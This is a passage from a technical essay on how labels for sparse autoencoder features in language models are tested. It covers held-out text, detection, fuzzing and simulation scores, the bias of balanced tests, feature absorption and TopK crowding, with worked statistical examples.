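Suppose a researcher fixes the feature, the label and the annotator's instructions before collecting new documents. If the concept were unrelated to the activation, every way of matching the annotations to the documents would be equally likely. A permutation test on the documents therefore gives a valid p-value whether the label came from top examples, a language model's guess, another group's paper or anywhere else. Neufeld, Perry and Witten list this as an advantage of sample splitting, since researchers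 can explore the first half in any way, however informal.

Selective inference, by contrast, looks close to useless for this purpose. It requires a mathematical description of every dataset that would have led to the same hypothesis, and no one can write that description when the hypothesis is a sentence that a language model produced after reading 40 snippets.

An SAE feature's activation and the annotation of the text both come from the same words, much as a cell's cluster and its gene counts come from the same RNA, but only the cluster and the counts share random noise. A gene count depends partly on which RNA copies the sequencing happened to capture. This chance variation affects both the cell's cluster and the test, which creates an association where none exists. An SAE calculates the same activation every time it gets the same text and context. The annotator may make mistakes, but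 there is no reason to expect mistakes made without seeing the activation to correlate with it. The activation and the annotation may still agree because both depend on the word "bridge", which is the association the label describes.

*Case Study* goes too far in saying that "the feature does not activate on deceptive text" would be a circular way to disprove a "deception" label, because the activations define the feature. They do define it, but they don't determine what new text will contain. A test of the label is circular only if it uses the original examples. If the feature turned out to be inactive on most new examples of deception, the label would be wrong.

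The argument depends on three conditions. The new text must not include copies of the passages that suggested the label, the units should be documents rather than tokens, for the reasons in the previous section, and the annotator should be independent of the network under study. If a language model annotates text when its own features are being tested, its annotations depend on those features. Suppose a "bridge" feature is wrongly active on passages about tunnels. The model might then annotate those passages as being about bridges, and the label would look better than it is. Using a different model makes this less likely, though two models with similar training may still share some mistakes. Some concepts, such as "text on which the model is uncertain", can't be annotated independently, because no one can identify them without running the model.

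### What fresh text doesn't settle

A label that passes a test on new text describes when the feature is active, but the feature may still not be a natural part of the network. *Case Study* suggests that features may belong to the dictionary rather than the model, and notes that two SAEs trained from different random starting points often share only some of their features. Text has structure of its own, including languages, topics and repeated phrases, and some of it might survive in the activations of almost any network. A dictionary could then yield tidy labels that pass tests on new text, whatever the network had learned. Comparing the results with those from random networks is a better way to check for this than testing on more text.

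An SAE can create the same problem as a median split. Suppose a model represents sentence length on a continuous scale, and an SAE happens to divide the scale between two features, one active on short sentences and one on long ones. The labels "short sentences" and "long sentences" would be accurate, with high precision and high sensitivity on new text, just as it is accurate to say that cells above the median have higher expression. But a researcher who concluded that the model sorts sentences into two kinds would be making the same mistake as a biologist who treats the two sides of an arbitrary cut as two cell types. To check, the researcher could plot both activations against sentence length, or train SAEs of other sizes and see whether the boundary moves.

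## How current automated labelling measures up

In most current pipelines, one language model writes a feature's label and another grades it on a few dozen snippets. Testing the label on new text avoids double dipping, but the choice of snippets still determines whether the grade reflects the feature's precision, its sensitivity or neither.

EleutherAI, the research group behind several common scores, treats the label as a classifier that predicts where the feature is active. This swaps the two terms, as in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, so the label's "recall" is the feature's precision and the label's "precision" is the feature's sensitivity. Below, "precision" and "sensitivity" always describe the feature.

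### Explain-and-simulate

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, for single neurons rather than SAE features. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and wrote an explanation. A model called the simulator read the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation at every token of some test passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, and most scores were low. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

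The test passages were a mix of the neuron's top activating passages and random ones, so a prediction could get credit without identifying the right tokens. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked 400 of these neurons. Predicting each passage's true average activation at every token gave a mean correlation of 0.288. Predicting 1 for the five top passages and 0 for the rest gave 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. GPT-4 was at somewhat of a disadvantage because it wasn't told which passages were the top ones. Still, an explanation that names only the general topic of the top passages could get much of the available score.

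Simulation also favours broad labels. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" would mark every "stop" and could still get a high correlation, since random passages seldom contain the word. For the same reason, they seldom contain cases that a feature misses, so the score measures sensitivity poorly.

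### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, a language model judges only whether a snippet activates the feature. EleutherAI sorts the feature's activating examples by activation strength, divides them into ten equal groups and draws five from each, then adds 20 random snippets that don't activate the feature. The model sees the label and five snippets at a time, and picks the ones it expects to activate the feature. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active snippets that the model picks and the share of inactive snippets that it rejects. Apart from the model's mistakes, the first share estimates the feature's precision.

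Fuzzing tests whether a label fits particular tokens. The original version uses 70 snippets that activate the feature. The program marks the active tokens in 50 of them and random inactive tokens in the other 20, and the judge has to say which snippets are marked correctly. The label "recipes" might score well in detection for a feature that responds to the word "oven", but it should score worse in fuzzing. In practice, EleutherAI found that its judge failed badly on the wrongly marked snippets. This version also includes no snippets on which the feature is inactive, so it can't show how often the feature fails to activate on text that contains the concept.

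SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for comparing SAEs, also uses a detection score. Chen reports that SAEBench shows the judge unmarked 21-token windows, and that the strongest activation was on the middle token in 180 of 200 windows. Detection doesn't itself require new text, but some studies add this safeguard. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines its detection score on held-out snippets.

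A score from 50 active and 20 inactive snippets is also fairly noisy. If the judge accepts 75% of active snippets and rejects 90% of inactive ones in the long run, the 95% margin of error for one feature is about 9 percentage points. A gap of a few points between the scores of two labels for the same feature therefore means very little, although an average over thousands of features can be quite precise.

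### What a balanced test hides

Suppose a perfect judge grades the label of Feature A, which is active on 800 of a million snippets and has a precision of 75% and a sensitivity of 60%. The test has 100 active snippets and 100 random inactive ones. The judge accepts 75 of the active snippets, because those contain the concept. The 400 snippets that the feature misses lie among 999,200 inactive ones, so a random 100 contain on average

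$$100 \times \frac{400}{999{,}200} \approx 0.04$$

of them. In 24 tests out of 25, there would be none. The judge then rejects all 100 inactive snippets, and the score is (75% + 100%)/2 = 87.5%.

A feature that was active on only 80 snippets, 60 of them with the concept, would get almost the same score, even though it would be inactive on 94% of the snippets with the concept. For any rare concept, a perfect judge's score is about (1 + precision)/2. Feature B scores only about 54.5%, despite being active on 90% of the snippets with its concept. The marker-gene lists that Liu and colleagues compared had similar precision but very different sensitivities, so they would have scored almost the same on this kind of test.

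As in the earlier example with 500 random inactive snippets, the sensitivity calculated from this sample would appear to be 99.9%. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, report this kind of figure for features of image models, using up to 100 active and 100 inactive held-out images. They balance the sets to reduce costs and make scores easier to compare. The distortion is smaller for common properties, such as glasses in a collection of faces.

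*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* keeps only features with a detection score above 0.7 when it analyses the wording of labels. By the formula, a score of 0.7 on a balanced test with a perfect judge corresponds to a precision of 40%, so a label could pass even if it fit fewer than half of the snippets that activate the feature.

Balanced tests can even give a higher score to a label that is too broad. The earlier algebra feature is active on 80% of algebra snippets, 2% of other mathematics and 0.1% of everything else. With a perfect judge, the label "mathematics" would score 88.2% and "algebra" 87.1%. "Mathematics" fits slightly more of the active snippets, and it adds few false positives because hardly any random inactive snippets are about mathematics.

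*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this bias. The study used language models to turn some of its labels into regular expressions (exact search patterns), then compared the matches with the features' activations. About half the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal and works best for labels about particular words.

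### Near-miss negatives and weaker activations

Harder negatives reveal when a label is too broad. If all the inactive snippets in the algebra test were about mathematics, a judge using the label "mathematics" would wrongly accept every one, and the score would fall from 88.2% to 38.5%. The label "algebra" would score 81.1%, losing some points because 12% of those snippets are about algebra even though the feature is inactive on them.

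Near misses can also help to estimate sensitivity. Suppose a keyword search finds 4,000 inactive snippets that might contain Feature A's concept, and all 400 missed cases are among them. A random 100 of the 4,000 would contain about 10 missed cases, which implies 400 in the whole pool. With 600 true positives, this gives the correct sensitivity of 600/1,000, or 60%. The researcher has to record the size of the pool to make this estimate. Any missed cases that the search doesn't find will make the estimate too high.

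Researchers often look for near misses among the activating examples of similar features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has one of the more careful recent designs. It uses up to 50 snippets on which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active, along with 50 random inactive snippets. It uses separate sets of articles to write and test labels, each with about 500,000 tokens, and samples activating examples from all four quarters of the activation range. Two language models each write labels and grade the other's.

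*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a test called discrimination scoring. It finds a feature's neighbours, the features most often active on the same text, and pairs snippets from the feature with snippets from each neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the feature's own snippet as the better match for the label. The paper also suggests a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide a detection score by the number of features that share the label. That seems too harsh, since a score of 0.9 would drop to 0.045 for a label that accurately fits 20 features.

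A low score on near misses can mean that the label is too broad or that the feature has poor sensitivity. In the second case, a similar feature may be active on real examples of the concept that the first feature missed, as with the two features for Arabic script. The judge would be right to accept those snippets, but the score would still drop. Someone has to read the disputed snippets to find out which problem it is.

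A label's score also depends on which active snippets the test uses. For the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, precision was 98% at strong activations and 81% overall. A perfect judge would score its label at 99% on a test using only strong activations and 90.5% on one using all activations. Sampling evenly from ten equal groups, as EleutherAI does, gives the overall figure. Reporting each group separately would also show how strong an activation must be for the label to be reliable.

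Strong activations can also mislead the model that writes the label. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for pale staining in tissue images. The feature's strongest examples could be empty slides. Labels for the tissue images averaged an F1 score of 63.6% when the labeller was given only the most extreme examples, and 69.9% when it was given a random selection from the top 60% of activations. Single-cell analysts avoid a similar problem by removing empty droplets before clustering the cells.

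Near misses were less useful for writing labels than for testing them. On synthetic faces, labels scored 65.9% when Meissen and colleagues showed the labeller random inactive images for contrast, but at most 59.7% when they chose the most similar inactive images. They suggest that real images differing only in the target concept are rare. Pairs edited by an image generator raised the score for faces to 67.2%, since the generator can easily remove a hat or glasses. Edited pairs did worse than random images for tissue and satellite photographs, where removing a concept such as "open water" means replacing most of the picture.

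Meissen and colleagues also tested their score on facial properties with known labels, using directions they had trained to detect those properties. The correct labels scored 88.2% and the automatic ones 85.2% to 87.5%. The labelling therefore worked well when a direction matched a clear concept. Even a correct label can score well below 100%, because the direction doesn't match the concept perfectly.

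### Clues in the test itself

A judge can sometimes get the right answer without using the label. Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing tests in which a language model received 20 activating snippets and five inactive ones, all with marked tokens. In activating snippets, the testing program marked only tokens with at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation. In inactive snippets, it marked as many tokens as were active, at any strength, in an average activating snippet. Chen calculates that inactive snippets averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9.

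Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, Chen found that a simple rule that counts the marks had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models given the tests. Using the rule requires knowing how many marks the inactive snippets have, but not the label. EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw, because it marks the same position in every inactive snippet.

The flaw seems to have had little effect on Llama 3.1 70B, the one judge that Chen retested closely. When both kinds of snippet had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the judge's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen also found no clear evidence that the clues had changed the ranking of features or SAEs. But nobody could have known this from the original scores. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score that a rule can reach without the label,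 and checking that a label from another feature does no better than that rule.

### Generating new text from the label

In generation scoring, EleutherAI gives a language model only the label, asks it to write ten texts that should activate the feature, and counts how many do. The texts are all new, and the score estimates the feature's sensitivity, which detection scoring does not show. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels and found that for many, none of the generated texts activated the feature. Tian and colleagues use the same basic approach on a larger scale.

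The generating model may write only the most obvious cases. For the "stop" feature, it might write ten sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". Ten texts is also a very small sample. If six of them activate the feature, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on such text runs from about 31% to 83%.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine generated and natural text in a set of four measures. For Clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare their activations with those of random natural text, using $|2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$. For a feature that is simply on or off, the earlier formula for the AUC, which counts ties as half, gives

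$$\text{Clarity} = |s - f|,$$

where $s$ is the share of generated texts that activate the feature and $f$ is the share of random texts that do. Since $f$ is usually tiny, Clarity is close to sensitivity on generated text.

Like the formula by Bykov and colleagues, the printed formula for Clarity gives no credit for ties. Read literally, it would assign −1 to a label whose texts never activated the feature, and taking the absolute value would turn this into a perfect score. Puri and colleagues report low Clarity for labels whose texts don't strongly activate the feature, so their software presumably handles ties differently.

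Two other measures, Responsiveness and Purity, use natural text from several levels of activation. A language model rates each snippet as not matching the label, partly matching or clearly matching, and the researchers discard the partial matches. Responsiveness applies the Clarity formula to the remaining snippets, while Purity averages precision over every possible activation threshold. Both depend on the mix of activation levels in the sample, so a Purity of 0.6 doesn't mean a precision of 60% in ordinary text. Discarding partial matches avoids some arguments about borderline cases, but it may also remove many of the near misses that make a test demanding. The fourth measure, Faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

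One of their examples shows why more than one measure is useful. A feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and Purity are high because the active snippets contain the word, but Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing.

Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features in each of several SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model. They wrote their own labels using one set of text and tested on another.

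| Labels | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Puri and colleagues' own labels score higher, but they had used FADE to refine their labeller's instructions, which may explain some of the lead. The larger SAE scores lower with both sets of labels, and they suggest that its features are narrower and harder to describe exactly. In a separate comparison of neuron labels, the 10% with the best simulation scores had lower Purity than the average label, so a high simulation score did not guarantee precision. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes labels in a structured language instead of free text, reports the FADE measures alongside EleutherAI's.

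### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score may come from a bad label or from a feature with no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these causes by leaving out the label. Their judge is given five snippets and has to find the "intruder". Four of the snippets activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

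Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time at the strongest activations. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human results, but detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48. This may be because detection, unlike the other two tasks, doesn't mark the active tokens.

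In another version, all five snippets activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength. When four snippets came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations of the same feature therefore often differ in content, which is another reason to test labels at every level of activation.

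An intruder test doesn't measure sensitivity. People could easily pick out one snippet about tax law among four about watermelons, even if the feature missed most text about watermelons. The test is more useful for diagnosing why a label scores badly. If people easily find the intruder, the label is probably at fault.

### Labels translated from activations

Some newer methods label features without activating examples. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate a model's activation vector into text, and Neuronpedia has tried giving the translator a feature's direction instead. This takes little compute and avoids having to choose examples. But the translator was trained on complete activation vectors, so its output for a single direction may be unreliable.

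*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also generates a label from the feature's internal representation. It filters features by having a language model compare activating examples with a reference label, and rejects features whose marked words have unrelated meanings. It is also strict about vague labels such as "things" or "terms". This filtering is a reasonable way to collect clean examples, but a method that works on the filtered features may do worse on a random sample.

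A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 compared ordinary labels with labels based on translated activations. The author took 40 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, wrote labels from each feature's five strongest examples and tested them on the next ten. The negative examples were texts that activated other features. For every labelling method, detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance.

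One ordinary label mentioned Redbubble, an online marketplace, which appeared in the feature's three strongest examples. The seventh strongest was a note about a software bug fix, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. Testing the label only on the examples it was based on would have missed this failure. The scores were all too low to show which method is better, and the author suspected that the scoring methods might be partly responsible.

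### Scoring a whole dictionary

Many papers use label scores to compare SAEs rather than individual labels. *Beyond Token Scale* includes a well-designed comparison of this kind. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE, a judge reads ten strongly activating passages from ten held-out documents, without knowing which SAE they come from. A feature passes if at least six passages share a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a repeated phrase, explains the pattern. The pass rate was 34.8% for an SAE trained on averages over long passages and 17.2% for one trained on single tokens. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 38% and 15% to 20%, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap.

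The judge finds the concept and counts its matches in the same ten passages, which is a mild form of double dipping. Of the 10,000 unrelated concepts in the earlier example, one or two would appear in at least six of ten random passages by chance. A second judge could check each concept on ten new passages. The double dipping affects both SAEs, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than either percentage.

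*Beyond Token Scale* also scores 1,000 labels per SAE, testing each label on four active and four inactive passages. Eight passages per label can be enough for an average, but they are too few to judge a single label. A label that fits 75% of active passages will fit all four in about 32% of tests.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out a different problem with averages. A plain average counts every feature equally, even though some are active far more often than others. For example, an SAE might have 9,900 features that are each active on one token in 100,000 and have label scores of 0.9, and 100 features that are each active on one token in ten and have label scores of 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90. Weighting each score by how often the feature is active gives about 0.50, because about ten of the poorly labelled features are active on a typical token, while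 any of the well-labelled ones is active on only about one token in ten.

When Smith and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE, the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that labels mostly got worse as SAEs used more features per token. Frequent features also tended to have worse labels than rare ones. The weighted average is useful for measuring how much of a model's ordinary activity the labels explain. It would be a poor guide to how well rare but important features are labelled, such as one for requests to build a weapon, so a paper should report both averages.

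### The case for cheap scores

The strongest argument for detection and fuzzing is their low cost. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that grading a million features on five examples each with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, would cost $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation. At those rates, testing 70 examples for each of the 34 million features in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $60,000 by detection and over $2 million by simulation. Searching for near misses for every feature would add a lot to either cost.

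This justifies using cheap scores to discard bad labels and sort search results. EleutherAI proposes mapping features with cheap methods first and using more expensive ones where needed. Carefully grading a random sample of 1,000 features is also affordable, and it gives a pass rate for the whole dictionary with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Anyone who plans to use a particular feature in a monitor should test its label separately, with near misses and a realistic base rate, even if its detection score is high.

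Most of the pipelines below measure precision in some form, but none directly estimates sensitivity in ordinary text.

| Pipeline | Held-out data | Precision | Sensitivity | Hard negatives | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-and-simulate | Varies by study | Mixed into a correlation | Hardly | No | Varies by study |
| Detection, EleutherAI | Not stated | Yes, at all activation levels | No | Tried separately | Error bars on averages |
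| Fuzzing, EleutherAI | Not stated | Yes, for marked tokens | No | Wrong tokens in activating snippets | Error bars on averages |
| Generation, EleutherAI | Yes, newly written text | No | On generated text only | No | Spread of scores |
| FADE, Puri and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but the sample affects it | On generated text only | No | Spread of scores |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Yes, separate articles | Yes, at all activation levels | Indirectly, through near misses | Yes | Two models grade each other's labels |
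| Image labels, Meissen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Too high for rare concepts | Not in the test | Variation across repeated runs |
| Intruder test, Paulo and Belrose | No label to test | Only whether examples share a pattern | No | No | Agreement between people and models |
| Census, *Beyond Token Scale* | New documents, but one set for finding and checking the concept | At strong activations only | No | No | 95% intervals |

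## Features that miss cases of their own concept

A feature can have an excellent label score and still be inactive on much of the text its label describes. Generation scoring can reveal this, but the cause could be either a label that is too broad or an unreliable feature, so Tian and colleagues test features without using their labels.

### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Tian and colleagues run a model over 2 million tokens and collect 15 snippets that activate a feature. Ten are the snippets that activate it most strongly, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. GPT-4.1 mini reads the snippets, with the active tokens marked, and writes ten new texts that share what the snippets have in common. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it is active. In early trials, the team also gave the writing model an automated label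 for the feature, but the new texts then activated the features less often, apparently because many labels were too general.

The main test used 10,000 of the about one million features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. After filtering, 2,061 features remained, and most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

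With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance. Almost none would score 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain the 23 that did.

The low scores would be weak evidence if the new texts were poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating snippets, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of 24 real activating snippets. They also rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. Most of the failed texts therefore seem to have been fair tests. But with so few real snippets, the gap of four percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the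 generated texts could be noticeably worse than real ones.

A text can also look right to a person but differ in a way that affects the model. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and these texts failed to activate it more often. Eight features had a label score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues suspect that three of them had zero sensitivity because their texts began with the target word.

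### Wider dictionaries and the effect of filtering

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs, and it remained when they adjusted for how often features were active. These designs included the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to avoid some of the problems of scale.

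These averages leave out many features. The first filter removed features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in the 2 million tokens. The second removed features that were inactive on more than a tenth of their own snippets after these were cut to about 21 tokens. The second filter is reasonable, because a feature that depends on a long passage would fail on short texts however reliable it was. But it removed 51% of the remaining features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

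The features that survive filtering are probably simpler than average. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the second filter and 0.98 after it, so the rejected features had scored much lower. If the same is true of the widest SAEs, filtering reduces the measured decline, although some of the low scores must come from cutting snippets short. The decline appeared with every cut-off that Tian and colleagues tried, so it is probably real. Its size is less certain, and the 6% figure can't be assumed to hold for a whole dictionary.

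### Feature splitting and absorption

A feature can miss cases of its concept because of feature splitting, in which a single feature of a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, because first letters are easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Each has low sensitivity if it is labelled "starts with L", but more precise labels would fix this, and someone who wants all the words can use both features.

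Splitting is fairly easy to detect. Chanin and colleagues train a simple classifier on the one feature that best predicts the letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, a feature seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption because the narrow feature has absorbed part of what the broad one should represent. When they set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Zeroing the feature had little effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. So the model still represented the first letter of "short", but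 the SAE had put that information in a feature that a reader would label only "short".

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. This fits the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in wide SAEs, though their test doesn't show what caused it.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

An example adapted from a proof by Chanin and colleagues shows why training produces absorption. Suppose a model represents mathematics by a direction $m$ and algebra by a direction $a$, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. All algebra is mathematics, so the activation vector is $m + a$ for algebra and $m$ for other mathematics.

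In the solution a reader would want, the mathematics feature has direction $m$, the algebra feature has direction $a$, and both have an activation of 1 on algebra. In the absorbed solution, the algebra feature has direction $m + a$, and the mathematics feature is inactive on algebra. The encoder can do this by giving the mathematics feature the weights $m - a$, so that its activation is 1 on ordinary mathematics and $1 - 1 = 0$ on algebra.

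Both solutions rebuild every vector perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty differs. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's direction, and $m + a$ has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With 10,000 snippets about mathematics, of which 4,000 are algebra, the totals (before multiplying by $\lambda$) are:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Each snippet of other mathematics | 1 | 1 |
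| Each snippet of algebra | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| All 10,000 snippets | 14,000 | about 11,700 |

Absorption lowers the penalty by 17% without reducing accuracy, so training favours it. The "mathematics" feature then has 100% precision but only 60% sensitivity. As with Feature A, a balanced detection test would not reveal the problem. If the mathematics snippets in this example were the only ones in a million, a perfect judge would give the label "mathematics" a score of about 99.8%.

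Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only with another. If the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the broad feature's activation was 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present. A threshold meant to improve precision could turn such weak activations into misses.

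Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "absorption". Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for something close to the reverse, in which one "fruit" feature replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. They assume a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature. If $k$ fruits are present and each differs from the general fruit direction by an amount $\alpha$, separate features rebuild the vector exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single "fruit" feature costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

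$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The penalty has to exceed $2\alpha^2$ with two fruits present, but only $1.25\alpha^2$ with five. The resulting feature could be very sensitive to fruit, but a search for a "pear" feature would find nothing. The paper distinguishes three meanings of "absorption" in the literature, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

### How many misses absorption explains

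In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) returned to the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that these features missed. In some of the sparsest SAEs, no feature represented the letter. In other cases, the model seemed to represent the letter weakly. For example, the features missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", only one of them because of absorption.

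The share varies a lot between SAEs. In one with about 4,000 features, the feature for S missed 682 tokens, and other features had absorbed 486 of them. One feature absorbed 306. It responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "estanding", and only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with S. Its concept therefore only partly overlaps with that of the S feature, whereas the narrow concept in the mathematics example lies entirely inside the broad one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found partial overlap for almost every absorbing feature.

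They also found that labels such as "starts with S" were wrong. The letter features responded to many tokens with the letter in second place, so "has the letter near the start" would be more accurate. Only 5% of the features they examined fit the "starts with" label well. Some misses therefore count as errors only because a person chose the concept in advance.

### Crowding in TopK autoencoders

A feature in a TopK SAE can also be inactive because too many others scored higher. If the SAE keeps the $k$ = 128 highest-scoring features, a feature that ranks 128th on one sentence may rank lower and be inactive on a paraphrase.

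Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o paraphrase sentences and measured how often a feature that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They trained SAEs with three widths and three values of $k$, in all nine combinations. Changing the width made little difference: average sensitivity for rare features stayed between 0.57 and 0.59. Increasing $k$ made a large difference:

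| | $k$ = 32 | $k$ = 64 | $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare features | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Inputs with a crowded cut-off | 10% | 27% | 54% |

Huang and colleagues call a cut-off crowded when the last feature kept and the first one rejected have scores less than 0.01 apart. Small changes in wording can then change which features are active. They sorted active features by distance above the cut-off and found that paraphrasing switched off 94% of the nearest group and 0.6% of the farthest. In a JumpReLU SAE, paraphrasing removed 62% of the activations nearest their feature's threshold and 1.5% of the farthest.

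Some features should become inactive when a sentence is paraphrased. In one pair of sentences, the paraphrase replaces "transcends" with "surpasses", so a feature for the word "transcends" should become inactive. Inactivity after a paraphrase is a fault only if the feature's label describes the meaning rather than the wording.

To fix this problem, Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss. For each feature that is active on the original sentence, the term compares the feature's score on the paraphrase with the scores of the eight features just below the cut-off. The loss goes up if the feature isn't ahead by a set margin. On new sentences, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction error barely changed (0.880 to 0.888). Simply widening the gap at the cut-off quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less sensitive.

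The repair may be less useful than the gain suggests. In a further check on rare features, the share that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69% to about 76%, but the share active on a paraphrase of a different sentence also rose, from 45% to 51%. Most of the gain therefore came with more activation on unrelated text, which could lower precision. The repair also had little effect on other models, with a gain of 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points for Gemma 2 9B.

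Tian and colleagues found the opposite relationship. Among SAEs of the same width, those with more active features per token had higher average sensitivity. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Most of the evidence from Tian and colleagues on very large dictionaries comes from JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed number of active features. Tian and colleagues also use new texts that imitate short snippets, whereas Huang and colleagues paraphrase sentences and average the activation vectors over all the tokens in each one.

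Huang and colleagues call a feature "rare" if it is active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors. The term could mislead, because they exclude anything rarer from the comparison. In their widest SAE, this leaves out about three-quarters of the features that are ever active. A feature for a concept found in one snippet in a thousand would probably be excluded.

Reducing $k$ isn't a simple fix either, because it can make features mix concepts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which 11 of 50 known concepts were present on average. An SAE with 11 active features recovered the concepts. With only 5, every feature also contained parts of concepts that tended to occur with its own, or negative parts of concepts that tended not to. This SAE had a lower reconstruction error than one built from the true concepts and also limited to 5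 active features (2.73 against 4.88), so training would favour the wrong features. With 18 active features, some features were mixed but many were still correct. A smaller $k$ might therefore keep features active more consistently across paraphrases but make them harder to label.

### Using several features for one concept

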